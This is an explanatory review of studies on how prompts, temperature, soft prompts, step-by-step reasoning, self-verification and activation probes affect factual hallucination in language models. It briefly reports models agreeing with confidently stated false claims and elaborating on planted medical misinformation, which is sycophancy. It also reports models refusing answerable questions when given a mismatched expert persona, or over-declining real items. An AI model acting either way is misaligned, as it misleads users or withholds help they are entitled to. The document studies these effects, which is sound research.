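Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested a warning of this kind in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to the models with and without a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. They counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real.

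Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives the results for six models and 300 cases. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran a similar test on GPT-5. These are the shares of responses that accepted the made-up detail:

| Model | No warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
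| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 8% |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o when the prompt included a warning, but worse when it didn't. A hospital that tested the two models with its usual prompt could therefore pick the wrong one.

These are large effects from one sentence. But every case contained a made-up detail, so a model that doubted every unusual term would have scored perfectly. The rates don't show whether the warning also makes models question real but rare diseases. A response could also pass by ignoring the made-up detail, which leaves the user's mistake uncorrected.

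*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a more recent study of 20 models, led by Mount Sinai, in which brief safety reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and 19 of the models improved. This is only indirect evidence about hallucination, because a harmful choice isn't the same as a false statement.

Warnings work less well when the false claim is plausible and the user keeps repeating it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who had settled on a wrong diagnosis. A model played the patient, using 1,273 cases from a medical exam dataset. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test had to pick one of four answers. Zuo and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt:

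- Bias warning: identify possible bias in what the patient says.
- Broad view: consider all relevant medical aspects before responding.
- Separation: separate objective data from the patient's opinions before deciding.

The figures are percentages of cases answered correctly. The last three columns all involve the biased patient.

| Model | Unbiased patient | Biased patient | Bias warning | Broad view | Separation |
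|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 29.6 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 39.8 | 33.0 |

The bias warning lowered accuracy in two of the six models and raised it by less than 2.5 points in three others. The broad instruction, which doesn't mention bias, raised accuracy in all six, by at most 5.5 points. It recovered more than half of the accuracy GPT-4o had lost, but only a small part of what the weaker models had lost. Because the models couldn't abstain, any drop in accuracy meant an equal rise in wrong answers.

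Zuo and colleagues suggest that the bias warning did little because the patient's bias is mixed in with believable symptoms. That may explain the contrast with Omar's results. A strong model can detect that a disease doesn't exist when a warning prompts it to check, but it has much less evidence of an error when a patient wrongly insists on a real disease. These simulated patients were also unusually stubborn, so the losses in ordinary conversations are probably smaller.

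### Expert personas

Many prompting guides recommend giving the model a role, such as "act like a world-class Python developer". Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of this advice by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. They asked six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions and about 300 similarly difficult ones, using several kinds of persona and no persona.

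Telling a model to answer as an expert did not consistently improve accuracy. Matching the expert to the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference, and the few gains were small and limited to particular models. These results would be expected if instructions add no knowledge, since telling a model it is a physicist does not give it any facts about physics.

However, some personas lowered accuracy. Asking the model to respond like a toddler did so in four of the six models. When the persona was an expert in the wrong field, some models refused to answer on the grounds that they lacked the expertise, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from refusals rather than false answers. The researchers still consider personas useful for setting the tone of a response.

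### Short answers and confident users

Instructions that only concern style can still affect accuracy. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions in English, French and Spanish. Some questions came from reliable sources and others from satirical articles and joking forum posts. One based on satire asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. One model took the satire seriously and described a secret agreement between France and Italy.

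Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral system prompts with ones that asked for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". They used several wordings of each so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrase. Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. They argue that this is because rejecting a false claim takes more words than accepting it. Developers have since replaced the leading models in the test, so the figures may not hold for current models.

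Brevity can also help, because a longer answer has more room for error. *HalluScore* (2026) found that Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, which averaged more than 20 words per answer, tended to give more partly false answers than GPT-5 and o3, which averaged 5 to 8 words. These are different models, so factors other than length may explain the difference. Min and colleagues' finding that errors become more frequent later in a biography is also consistent with an effect of length. A limit on length therefore seems safer when the question is sound than when it rests on a false claim. Le Jeune and colleagues did not test asking for short answers except when the question contains a mistake.

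The user's phrasing also affects how well models reject false claims. Le Jeune and colleagues presented false or controversial claims to 17 models in tones ranging from unsure ("Could it be true that...") to confident ("I firmly believe that..."). A confident tone made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%. This tendency to agree with users is called sycophancy, and users can partly avoid it by asking a neutral question.

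### Lowering the temperature

Developers sometimes try to prevent hallucination with a setting instead of an instruction. The temperature, $T$, controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If token $i$ has the raw score $s_i$, the model chooses it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the model's favourite tokens. At zero, the model always picks the top one.

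Suppose a model answers a question with a single token and, at $T = 1$, gives a 60% probability to one date and 40% to another. At $T = 0.5$, the probabilities are 69% and 31%, and at zero they are 100% and 0%. Lowering the temperature to zero therefore removes the errors if the more likely date is correct, but makes the model answer wrongly every time if it isn't.

In Omar's test with made-up medical details, lowering the temperature made no real difference, according to Medical Economics. Zuo and colleagues tried four temperatures from 1 to 0. With unbiased patients, lower settings raised accuracy by 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With biased patients, they gave the stronger models no consistent benefit and lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B by 13.3 points. The patient's insistence had presumably made the wrong diagnosis the most likely answer, and a lower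 temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* raises the concern that a low temperature may also cause a model to overlook rarer diagnoses.

### The cost of relying on wording

Instructions need no training or access to the weights, they add only a few words to each question, and a developer can add or remove them immediately. Anyone with access to the prompt can also read what the model was told to do, although this doesn't show whether the model did it.

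The main cost is unpredictability. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, propose a measure of how much a model's hallucination rate depends on the prompt:

$$\text{prompt sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|H_i - \bar H\right|$$

Here $H_i$ is the model's hallucination rate with prompt $i$, and $\bar H$ is its average over all $n$ prompts. The median for the models they tested was 0.079, so the rate with a given prompt was typically about 8 percentage points from the model's average. For the two prompts in the clinical tests, with and without a warning, the formula gives 0.15 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for GPT-5. These values aren't comparable with the median, because the researchers designed the warning to change the rate, but they show that a newer model can be more sensitive to a prompt than an older one. *From GPT-3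 to GPT-5* (2026) lists prompt sensitivity among limitations that have persisted through every generation of OpenAI's models.

A developer therefore has to retest a prompt whenever the model changes. Girish Nadkarni, one of Omar's co-authors, similarly argues in ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* that one test before deployment isn't enough, because providers keep updating their models. Each test should include ordinary questions as well as traps, because traps alone won't reveal whether a prompt makes the model refuse or doubt too much.

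Instructions can also conflict. A system prompt might ask the model to give brief, helpful answers and also to point out doubtful claims. Le Jeune and colleagues' results suggest that asking for brevity could undo some of the benefit of the second instruction.

### Soft prompts

A developer with access to the weights can use a training algorithm to find a prompt instead of guessing which words will work. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors placed before the user's question. Training adjusts these vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any words. The model's weights don't change, so the method is somewhere between prompting and fine-tuning.

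Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, trained soft prompts for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma prompt had 40 vectors and required training 1,157,120 parameters, equal to about 0.009% of the model's parameter count. A typical LoRA setup for the same model would train about 148 million.

They used 8,600 questions that each had a correct answer, $f$, and a false one, $h$. For these questions, training minimized

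$$(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{CE}(a) + \mu\,\mathrm{CE}(f) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(h) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

CE, or cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for giving a text a low probability, and $a$ is an admission such as "I don't know". The minus sign makes the false answer less likely. The last term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. For Gemma, $\mu$ rose from 0.4 to 0.9 during training, which shifted the emphasis from abstaining to answering correctly. Training on another 27,000 trivia questions, with only correct answers, helped preserve the model's ability to answer.

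Siddiqui and colleagues compared the soft prompts with a plain instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. These are averages over five sets of questions, per 100 questions:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no addition | 32.4 | 63.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemma, plain instruction | 29.6 | 63.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma, soft prompt | 33.3 | 60.4 | 6.3 |
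| Llama, no addition | 26.0 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama, plain instruction | 24.6 | 63.9 | 11.5 |
| Llama, soft prompt | 28.2 | 66.0 | 5.9 |

The soft prompts slightly increased right answers and slightly reduced wrong ones. Most individual gains were only one or two percentage points on sets of at most 500 questions, so many could be due to chance. The largest was on WebQuestions, a set of real search queries, where Llama's wrong answers fell from 52% to 41% and its right answers rose from 45% to 52%. On two other sets, Llama gave more wrong answers with the soft prompt because it abstained less.

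The formula may explain why abstention changed so little. It pairs every question with both "I don't know" and the correct answer, whether or not the model knows that answer, so it doesn't indicate which questions the model should decline. R-Tuning and the question-specific RL rewards depend on that information.

Siddiqui and colleagues describe one of their ten comparisons, Llama on the medical questions in MedHallu, as a failure for the soft prompt. Right answers fell from 22% to 19%, and wrong ones from 67% to 64%. The plain instruction cut wrong answers much further, to 47%, but right ones fell to 15%. They rank the methods by an F-score that penalises each abstention half as much as a wrong answer, and on that score the plain instruction does worse than no instruction (18.9 compared with 23.2). It does better than no instruction on right answers minus wrong ones (−32 compared with −45).

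The comparison also puts the plain instruction at a disadvantage because it used two base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. The same instruction might work better with a chat model.

A soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can remove it and get the original model back, without the lasting factual forgetting that fine-tuning can cause. But its vectors have no readable meaning, so people can't inspect it by reading it, as they can with written instructions. Each model also needs its own soft prompt. Training one requires access to the layer that turns tokens into vectors, so users of closed commercial models are limited to written prompts.

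## Do step-by-step reasoning and self-checking make answers more factual?

A model can also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The simplest way to get one is to add "Think step by step" to the prompt. Developers train reasoning models to write one by default. The extra text lets a model work through intermediate steps but adds no outside information, so its effect on factual errors depends on what causes them.

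### Errors that extra steps can fix

Some errors come from combining facts badly. In the questions about two similar scientists, models had often learned the deciding fact but didn't apply it, and writing out the steps can help them do so. Other errors come from facts missing from the weights. Reasoning can't supply those, although it sometimes leads to a good guess. A model may also have stored a fact that it can't produce when asked directly.

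*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. It counts a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it when given the text that precedes it in the source Wikipedia article. Among the facts that reasoning models couldn't recall directly, thinking recovered 40–65% of those they had stored but only 5–20% of those they hadn't. It helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20 points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for the most-visited ones.

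Surprisingly, reasoning helps even with questions that need no working out, such as where a band played its first show. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on 1,000 SimpleQA questions was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. Much of the gain in single answers therefore seems to come from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. Filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse again.

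The content of the reasoning also matters, because recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one. The model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. It also answered correctly without reasoning when Gekhman and colleagues put the listed facts in the prompt, leaving out the one that revealed the answer.

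The risk is that the recalled facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with web searches and found that 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, but a smaller gap remained when comparing different attempts at the same question. That gap is still a correlation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of introducing a false fact.

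### What a "think step by step" prompt adds

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the prompt "Think step by step" on 198 PhD-level science questions. They asked each question 25 times with that prompt and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly. The questions are multiple-choice, so a rise in accuracy means a roughly equal fall in wrong answers.

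For models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt usually raised average accuracy. The largest gains were 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o-mini's 4.4% gain could have been chance. But the answers often became less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2%, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly improved on this measure. Reasoning can apparently cause a model to make mistakes on questions it would otherwise get right every time. Responses also took 35% to 600% longer, which added about 5 to 15 seconds per question.

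Models with built-in reasoning gained little from a step-by-step prompt. Accuracy rose by about 3% for o3-mini and o4-mini but fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and responses took 20–80% longer. The gains for the older models overstate the value of adding the prompt, because many of them already reason a little unless told not to. All eight models are now old, and few current ones would need the prompt.

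### Why agreement isn't independent evidence

When step-by-step reasoning leads a model to different answers to the same question, a developer can sample several and keep the most common one. This method, called self-consistency, assumes that correct answers are more likely to match each other than wrong ones are.

The samples all come from the same weights, however, so drawing several is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking several people. For the model that gives a 60% probability to one date and 40% to another, a majority vote picks the first date 68% of the time with five samples and about 98% with 101. More samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's more probable answer, without making that answer more likely to be true. With enough samples, voting has the same effect here as setting the temperature to zero.

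Reasoning can make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 academic questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Two of the models, Qwen3 8B and 32B, can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers would match:

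$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is how many gave the answer $a$. If three of four wrong answers are the same, $C$ is 0.5. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons (two models on five test sets). On one mathematics set, the smaller model's average rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The pattern held when Althoubi looked only at questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

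Reasoning also left far fewer questions on which the model was usually wrong, so this doesn't make it harmful overall. But it does limit what voting can add. On the same mathematics set, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 3.5 points for models without reasoning and 1.1 points for reasoning models, which had less room to improve. Weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence didn't reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test set.

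Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question is still a useful reason to abstain, as when Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice. Agreement is much weaker evidence of whether an answer is correct. Althoubi cites work by Tan and colleagues (2025) on errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples. A detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 on errors that varied between samples.

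### Chain-of-Verification

Asking the same question again invites the same mistake. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, instead had a model ask itself different questions about its draft. One of their examples is a request for politicians born in New York City:

1. **Draft.** The model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
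2. **Plan checks.** It reads the draft and writes a question about each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Answer the checks.** Without seeing the draft, it answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. **Revise.** It compares these answers with the draft and writes a new list, which keeps Trump but leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

The method works only if the model answers the checks more accurately than it wrote the draft. On list questions like this one, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the checks correctly. One likely reason is that the model can recall a birthplace from a name more easily than names from a birthplace. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) found a similar gap inside chains of thought. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples it analysed, the model got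 the fact right when asked about it separately.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several versions on Llama 65B, an early open model. In the joint version, the model plans and answers the checks in one prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers all the checks in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version gives each check its own prompt, and "factor+revise" adds another prompt per check to compare the answer with the draft. The table shows the share of items or facts that were right and the number of model calls for a draft with ten claims, assuming one check per claim.

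| Version | Calls for ten claims | Birthplace lists | Wikipedia category lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 1 | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 3 | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 4 | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 13 | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor+revise | 23 | – | – | 71.4% |

The joint version does worst because a model that can see its draft tends to repeat it. Hiding the draft in the two-step version raised the scores on the two kinds of list by another 7 and 6 points and took only one extra call. Giving each check its own prompt added almost nothing on category lists and did slightly worse on birthplaces, but each set had only about 55 questions, so small differences mean little. Checks phrased as yes-or-no questions worked less well than open questions, and in some examples ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained.

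Some true items disappear along with the false ones. These are the averages per question or biography, using the version with the highest score for each task:

| Task | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace lists | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
| Wikipedia category lists | 0.55 → 0.52 | 4.05 → 1.52 |
| Biographies (estimated) | 9.3 → 8.8 | 7.3 → 3.5 |

Checking removed an estimated half of the false facts in the biographies and only one in twenty of the true ones. These estimates are based on the published scores and the average number of facts, which fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The birthplace lists, however, lost over a third of their correct names. On a fourth task, short questions with several answers, the factored version raised the share of the model's answers that were correct from 40% to 50%, and the share of expected answers it found from 38% to 46%.

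Plain chain-of-thought prompting did not help on any of these tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried it on a different model, Llama 2 70B Chat, and the share of correct names in birthplace lists fell from 12% to 8%. The model's biographies scored about the same with and without the prompting. Open-ended recall requires little reasoning, and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning alone includes no instruction to check anything.

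Checking makes responses slower as well as more expensive. The factored checks can run at the same time, so the 23 calls of factor+revise take about as long as five calls in a row (draft, plan, answer, compare and revise), but the user can't see a final answer until the last call finishes. However, the checks leave a readable record of which claims the model reconsidered.

The method also can't correct a fact that the model gets wrong in both its first answer and its check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, the method may confirm false answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. In the original tests, PerplexityAI, which searches the web, still did better than the method on very rare facts.

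### Do reasoning models make more factual errors?

The evidence conflicts, partly because reasoning models differ from other models in many ways besides reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one dispute. Some researchers found that training with both supervised fine-tuning and RL reduces hallucination, while using only one increases it. Others found that RL often increases hallucination even after supervised fine-tuning.

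Reasoning models have made more factual errors in several tests. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". Reasoning models were often more likely than smaller general-purpose models to describe these things as real. However, testing only invented terms can't show whether a model refuses too often, and the models that declined the most questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models made substantially more false claims in long answers.

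*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) found a different problem with reasoning when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended computer science articles under strict conditions. Without reasoning, the models broke the conditions 66–75% of the time but described the articles accurately. With reasoning, they broke the conditions 13–26% of the time, but they changed details of real articles to fit the conditions and invented more articles. A false date on a real article is harder for a reader to notice than an article that is off-topic or too old.

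Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources for evidence that a specific change improves a model's reasoning but makes it less factual, with everything else held equal. None established this. They note that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning is harmless.

Reasoning may improve recall while some kinds of reasoning training discourage abstention, which would explain much of the conflict. Shi and colleagues found that RL with right-or-wrong rewards made models attempt far more unanswerable problems. A model that recalls more facts but also guesses more will do better on tests that count right answers and worse on tests that ask about invented terms. Developers could change both effects through training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default, and that RL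 on factual questions can improve their recall.

### Reasoning can hide the signs of an error

Even when step-by-step reasoning reduces errors, the remaining ones can be harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested eight hallucination detectors on the answers of four open models. On MMLU, step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 81% to 92%, but the probabilities the model gave its answers became a worse guide to which were right (AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76). The model became more confident overall, including in its wrong answers.

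AUROC fell in 440 (57%) of the 768 combinations of model, prompt, dataset, detector and marking method. Methods that ask the model to judge itself can get much worse. In one example, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film, wrote that it was relying on IMDb and Wikipedia, and raised its stated certainty from 0.2 to 1.0.

Detectors that compare several samples were less affected. EigenScore got worse in 48 of its 96 tests, about what chance would produce, while a detector that prompts a model to compare the samples got worse in 68. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. These results could both be true if reasoning makes disagreement between samples a weaker warning sign but weakens stated confidence even more. The studies used different models and questions, and neither shows how well these detectors work on today's reasoning models.

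### Training the check into the model

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check themselves as part of writing an answer. Their method, VeriFY, builds a training example, or trace, from each trivia question:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a check question that approaches the same fact differently, for instance by rephrasing it.
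3. The model answers the check question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the check question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the trace ends with the answer, and if they don't, it ends with an abstention.

The training set includes a trace only if the first answer was right and the two answers agreed, or the first answer was wrong and the two disagreed. This avoids teaching the model to trust a wrong answer, but it also excludes examples of errors the model repeats consistently, which are the ones self-consistency misses.

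Many traces contain false answers, and ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce them. VeriFY therefore leaves them out of the training penalty, a step known as masking. In the simplest form, the penalty is

$$-\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\;\sum_{t\in s_j}\log p(t \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

where $s_j$ is one stage of the trace, $t$ is a token in it, and $H_j$ is 1 if the stage contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. The model still reads the false answer as context for the later stages, but training doesn't make that answer more likely. A stricter form, span masking, also leaves out everything before the last false answer.

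Altinisik and colleagues compared VeriFY with two other methods. Knowledge probing, which resembles R-Tuning, trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. Their version of self-consistency samples several answers when someone uses the model and abstains if they disagree. These are results on TriviaQA, per 100 questions, with span masking for VeriFY:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: right / wrong / abstained | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong / abstained | Gemma-3-12B: right / wrong / abstained |
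|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 / 22.0 / 0.9 | 79.9 / 14.8 / 5.3 | 76.8 / 23.1 / 0.1 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 / 6.9 / 28.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 / 20.3 | 62.4 / 6.4 / 31.3 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 / 11.3 / 14.6 | 58.4 / 2.1 / 39.5 | 72.8 / 13.7 / 13.5 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 / 10.0 / 15.3 | 75.8 / 9.7 / 14.5 | 70.9 / 7.2 / 21.9 |

Across all eight models tested, VeriFY with span masking cut wrong answers by 34% to 76% and lowered right answers by 1 to 6 per 100 questions. Recall, the share of known questions that the model still answers, was between 85% and 94%, so the models declined some questions they had previously answered correctly. The paper's abstract gives reductions of 9.7–53.3% and a loss of recall of 0.4–5.7%, which are hard to match to these results.

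VeriFY clearly beats knowledge probing at keeping right answers, but its advantage over checking at answer time is less certain. Self-consistency did almost as well on Gemma-2-9B without any training. It did badly on the Llama models and the smaller Qwen model, which Altinisik and colleagues attribute to the models' inability to compare their own samples reliably. A stronger judge, like the one they used to build VeriFY's training data, might fix that. They also tried disturbing the model at answer time by putting an unrelated question and answer before the real question. Gemma-2-9B then declined many more questions it could answer than it did with VeriFY, with recall of 77% compared with 94%. But an unrelated question is a much cruder test than a relevant check, and their baselines don't include Chain-of-Verification.

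Compared with training on whole traces, span masking mainly made the models abstain less, which was not its stated purpose. It increased right answers in all eight models, but also increased wrong answers in five.

The skill carries over only partly to new questions. After training on TriviaQA with the simpler masking, Gemma-2-9B was right on 56% of the HotpotQA questions it attempted, up from 44%. Self-consistency also reached 56%, with nearly the same recall. Traces from one model family also worked poorly for another, so a developer needs to build new traces for each family. After training on traces from a Qwen model, Gemma-2-9B abstained on only 1.5% of questions.

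VeriFY moves most of the work of checking into training. The trained model writes its check and its answer in a single call, whereas factor+revise needs five calls for even one claim. The check still adds tokens to every response, and the model can see its first answer while writing the check, as in the joint version of Chain-of-Verification. Training on check answers that the model wrote without seeing its first answer may make it less likely to repeat that answer.

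The Qatar institute that developed VeriFY already uses self-verification traces to reduce hallucination in a 27-billion-parameter Arabic and English model, described in *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The previous version used knowledge probing instead. The new model scores higher on general benchmarks, but it is also three times the size of the best earlier one and has different training data, so the scores don't show how much the traces help.

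## Can a model's internal activity show that a claim is false?

Self-checking relies on text the model writes, so it misses any mistake the model makes in both its answer and its check. A detector can instead use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If these differ between true and false claims, a developer could flag doubtful claims as the model writes them, without prompting it again.

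### Reading activations with a probe

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to those numbers. The feed-forward part of each layer also computes intermediate numbers, 14,336 of them per token in Llama-3.1-8B. Each intermediate number comes from one neuron, the smallest unit that researchers usually study.

The standard detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

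$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $p$ the estimated probability that the claim is false. Suppose a probe reads only three activations, with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and a constant of −1. One claim produces the activations 0.5, −1 and 2, so the total is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.8 and $p$ is 0.69. Another produces 0.5, 1 and −0.5, which gives a total of −0.4 and a $p$ of 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe flags only the first claim.

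Developers fit a probe's weights to activations from answers they have already marked right or wrong. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, prefer a simple probe because its success shows that the information is easy to read from the activations and isn't the product of a complicated classifier. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better detection with small neural networks.

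A probe is trained on statements labelled true or false, but it can use only the information in the model's activations. If the model's training text repeated a myth often enough, the myth may produce much the same activations as a fact. A probe usually detects the model's uncertainty or its unfamiliarity with the subject, so it may miss a false claim in which the model has high confidence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

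*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence about this signal. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, because single neurons are hard to interpret. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron can respond to several unrelated things (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

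A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a sum of a few features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_j$, and $a_j$ is how active the feature is. Training penalises reconstruction error and the number of active features.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones, or the reverse. The best features, in the middle layers, distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active for "Michael Jordan", and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

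Changing these features changed whether the model answered. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the smaller Gemma model declined almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. With the "known" feature turned up, it invented details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The "unknown" feature also reduced the attention that later layers gave to the name, which disrupts how the model usually retrieves facts about it.

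*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a signal for a familiar name switches the refusal off. The model can hallucinate when this mechanism misfires, which could happen if a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model never learned the fact in question. A detector based only on familiarity with names would miss such errors.

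Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones when a model does answer. The best feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The score is modest, but it is much easier to find out what the feature responds to than to interpret the thousands of weights in a probe.

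### Flagging invented names in long answers

Most probe studies use short questions with one answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token of a long answer as the model writes it. They focused on names, dates, citations and similar details because these have clear boundaries and can often be checked with a web search. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, since the error in "born in 2002" may lie only in the last digits.

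For long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained LoRA adapters inside the model reached 0.90. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details, the LoRA version caught 72% of the unsupported ones. In an answer with 100 details, 20 of them unsupported, it would flag about 14 unsupported details and 8 supported ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

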